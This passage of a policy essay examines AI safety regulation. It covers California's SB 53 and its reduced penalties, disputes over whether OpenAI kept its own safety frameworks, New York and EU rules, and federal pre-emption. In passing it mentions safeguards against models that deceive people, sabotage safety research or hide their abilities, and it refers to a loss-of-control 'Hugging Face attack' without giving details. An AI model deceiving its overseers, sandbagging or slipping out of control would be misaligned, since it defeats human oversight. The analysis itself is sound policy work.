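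Late amendments in the legislature weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excusing false statements made in good faith. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes these changes to lobbying by the technology industry.

A penalty this small barely changes a large company's calculation. In the example from the first section, keeping the promise cost the company $20 million, and breaking it cost $15 million on average. A single $1 million fine raises the average cost of breaking it to $15.3 million. But most of that cost came from the chance that a breach would lead to a new law. If legislators consider the matter settled once SB 53 is law, that threat disappears and the expected cost of a breach drops to 0.3 × (10 + 1) = $3.3 million. A weak law could therefore give a company less reason to keep its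 promise than a voluntary pledge did.

Californian legislators don't seem to regard the matter as settled, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the rules cover a limited set of events, mostly ones that occur outside testing. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

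Eleven days later OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and the amendment could be worthwhile whichever is the real one.

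### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project, which runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its first allegation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

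OpenAI argued in its defence that its framework requires these safeguards only if a model also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

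OpenAI may well have meant the rule that way all along, but it published the clarification in the safety report for the model in dispute. If a company can settle a doubt about its own rules in its own favour on the day it releases a model, a legal duty to follow those rules adds little. A court could reject the company's reading, but only the attorney general can bring a case, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

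The second allegation came in September and concerned a newer document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

OpenAI had published this document in May as its official framework under SB 53. It sorts risks into four categories (cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) and sets three severity tiers for each except manipulation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either model in any category. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

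The new framework gives OpenAI some discretion over using risk tiers. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers without publishing them. But SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessment results, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, so withholding these summaries could break the law even if the framework permits it.

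Neither allegation had led to a publicly announced penalty by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, but under its older consumer protection and nuisance laws.

### One document for the law and another for the public

OpenAI now has two frameworks. The new one is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. The February allegation relied on the Preparedness Framework. In a future dispute, OpenAI could answer that SB 53 no longer obliges it to follow that document.

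Anthropic made a similar split before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the company's legal document as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which has an interest in finding fault, but companies do have an incentive to write such documents, because their lawyers will want anything a court may enforce to promise as little as possible.

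Having two documents means that SB 53 enforces the companies' weaker promises and leaves the stronger ones voluntary. There is still a reasonable case for the arrangement, because a company that had to treat every experimental safety measure as a legal duty might stop experimenting, or stop publishing what it tried.

### What New York and the EU add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the law closer to California's. They also removed a requirement for a third party to review each company's safety plan (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI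 Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). About six months later, AI companies promised Trump outside review.

New York's most important addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules. California's attorney general can only enforce what a company has chosen to promise. If the New York office writes rules on what a framework must contain, companies there will lose some of that choice. But it could also require no more than California does.

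The EU gives companies less say over what they commit to. Its AI Act sets the duties, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and campaigners. A company can sign the code and use it to show compliance, or it must show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

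The EU code and the companies' voluntary policies have a lot in common. When METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, it drew mainly on the code's safety chapter and, to a lesser extent, on what companies had already published. OpenAI uses its new framework for both the EU code and SB 53, so Californians may benefit from European requirements that California's law doesn't include.

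European fines are also large enough to affect a company's decision to comply. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. With the same 0.3 chance of detection, that fine would make the expected cost of a breach about $183 million, far more than the $20 million cost of compliance. But the Commission has had the power to impose it only since August 2026, and if it proves reluctant to use that power, the deterrent will be much smaller.

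### Where pledges still stand in for law

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. An AI bill stalled in the Senate on 29 September 2026, the day the six companies signed their accord. The accord was at most part of the reason, because Congress was already at an impasse and the president opposed legislation. But opponents of a bill could cite the accord in arguing against one.

Several federal proposals remain, including the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on outside evaluators that OpenAI supports (Rubio-Licht). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. The companies have also published their own plans. OpenAI's plan would not let an evaluator stop a release. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as it can ground an aircraft,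 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

This support for legislation counts against the view that companies sign pledges only to avoid laws, but a company can safely endorse a strict bill that it expects to fail. Continued support when the bill is close to passing would be stronger evidence.

Britain has moved even more slowly. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, but by December 2026 it had not passed such a law, and the newest British commitments were the voluntary Dumfries House Principles. The Seoul pledge may have made it easier for the government to delay, but the government had other reasons, including its wish to stay close to the Trump administration.

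### Could federal law cancel the state laws?

Congress can override state laws, a power known as pre-emption, and the technology industry has asked it to do so for AI. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The following month, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies would have to win in court.

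In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that its recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Adopting that plan would turn a legal duty back into a voluntary promise. American companies would still have to comply with EU rules, but the attorneys general of California and New York could no longer enforce the companies' frameworks.

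A federal law with real duties could be better than the state laws it replaced. Companies would have one set of rules, and the federal government could check companies using classified knowledge that no state has. The objection is to removing the state laws before the federal duties are in place, because companies would then have much less reason to accept those duties.

### Tested text or bought time?

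AI offers good evidence for the view that pledges are a first draft of the law. About 16 months passed between the Seoul summit and SB 53, compared with 11 years for the carmakers. Legislators could require safety frameworks because companies had already written a dozen, so nobody could say the duty was impossible. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, argues that SB 53 is right not to prescribe details, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards.

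California's SB 53 mostly wrote into law the companies' pledge to have a safety framework. It left out the promise that would restrict companies most, which they made in Seoul: not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. California can enforce that promise only if a company writes it into the framework the law requires and leaves it there.

Critics think California lost time when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. This earlier bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state policy by about two years. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It is hard to blame the pledges for this delay. Eight members of Congress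 who urged Newsom to act against the bill argued that its concerns were "hypothetical", not that voluntary promises were enough.

The carmakers' promise produced official figures that showed its failure, and the Commission had already said what it would do if the promise failed. Their case suggests that a pledge is likely to speed up a law under those conditions. The September accord has dates for setting up audits, but it has no measure of safety that a company could fail, no duty to give the government the results, and no threat of a law if the audits go badly. It mentions a possible law but sets no date for one. If Congress takes up the subject again in two years, the companies may have kept all the useful evidence to themselves.

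The News International reports that in September California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, although the article gives no details. Such a law could supply some of what the accord lacks, including a definition of an independent auditor. Gallagher suggests a model from accounting, in which a specialist private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The companies' experience would still inform the rules, but the companies would no longer write the standards that their own auditors apply.
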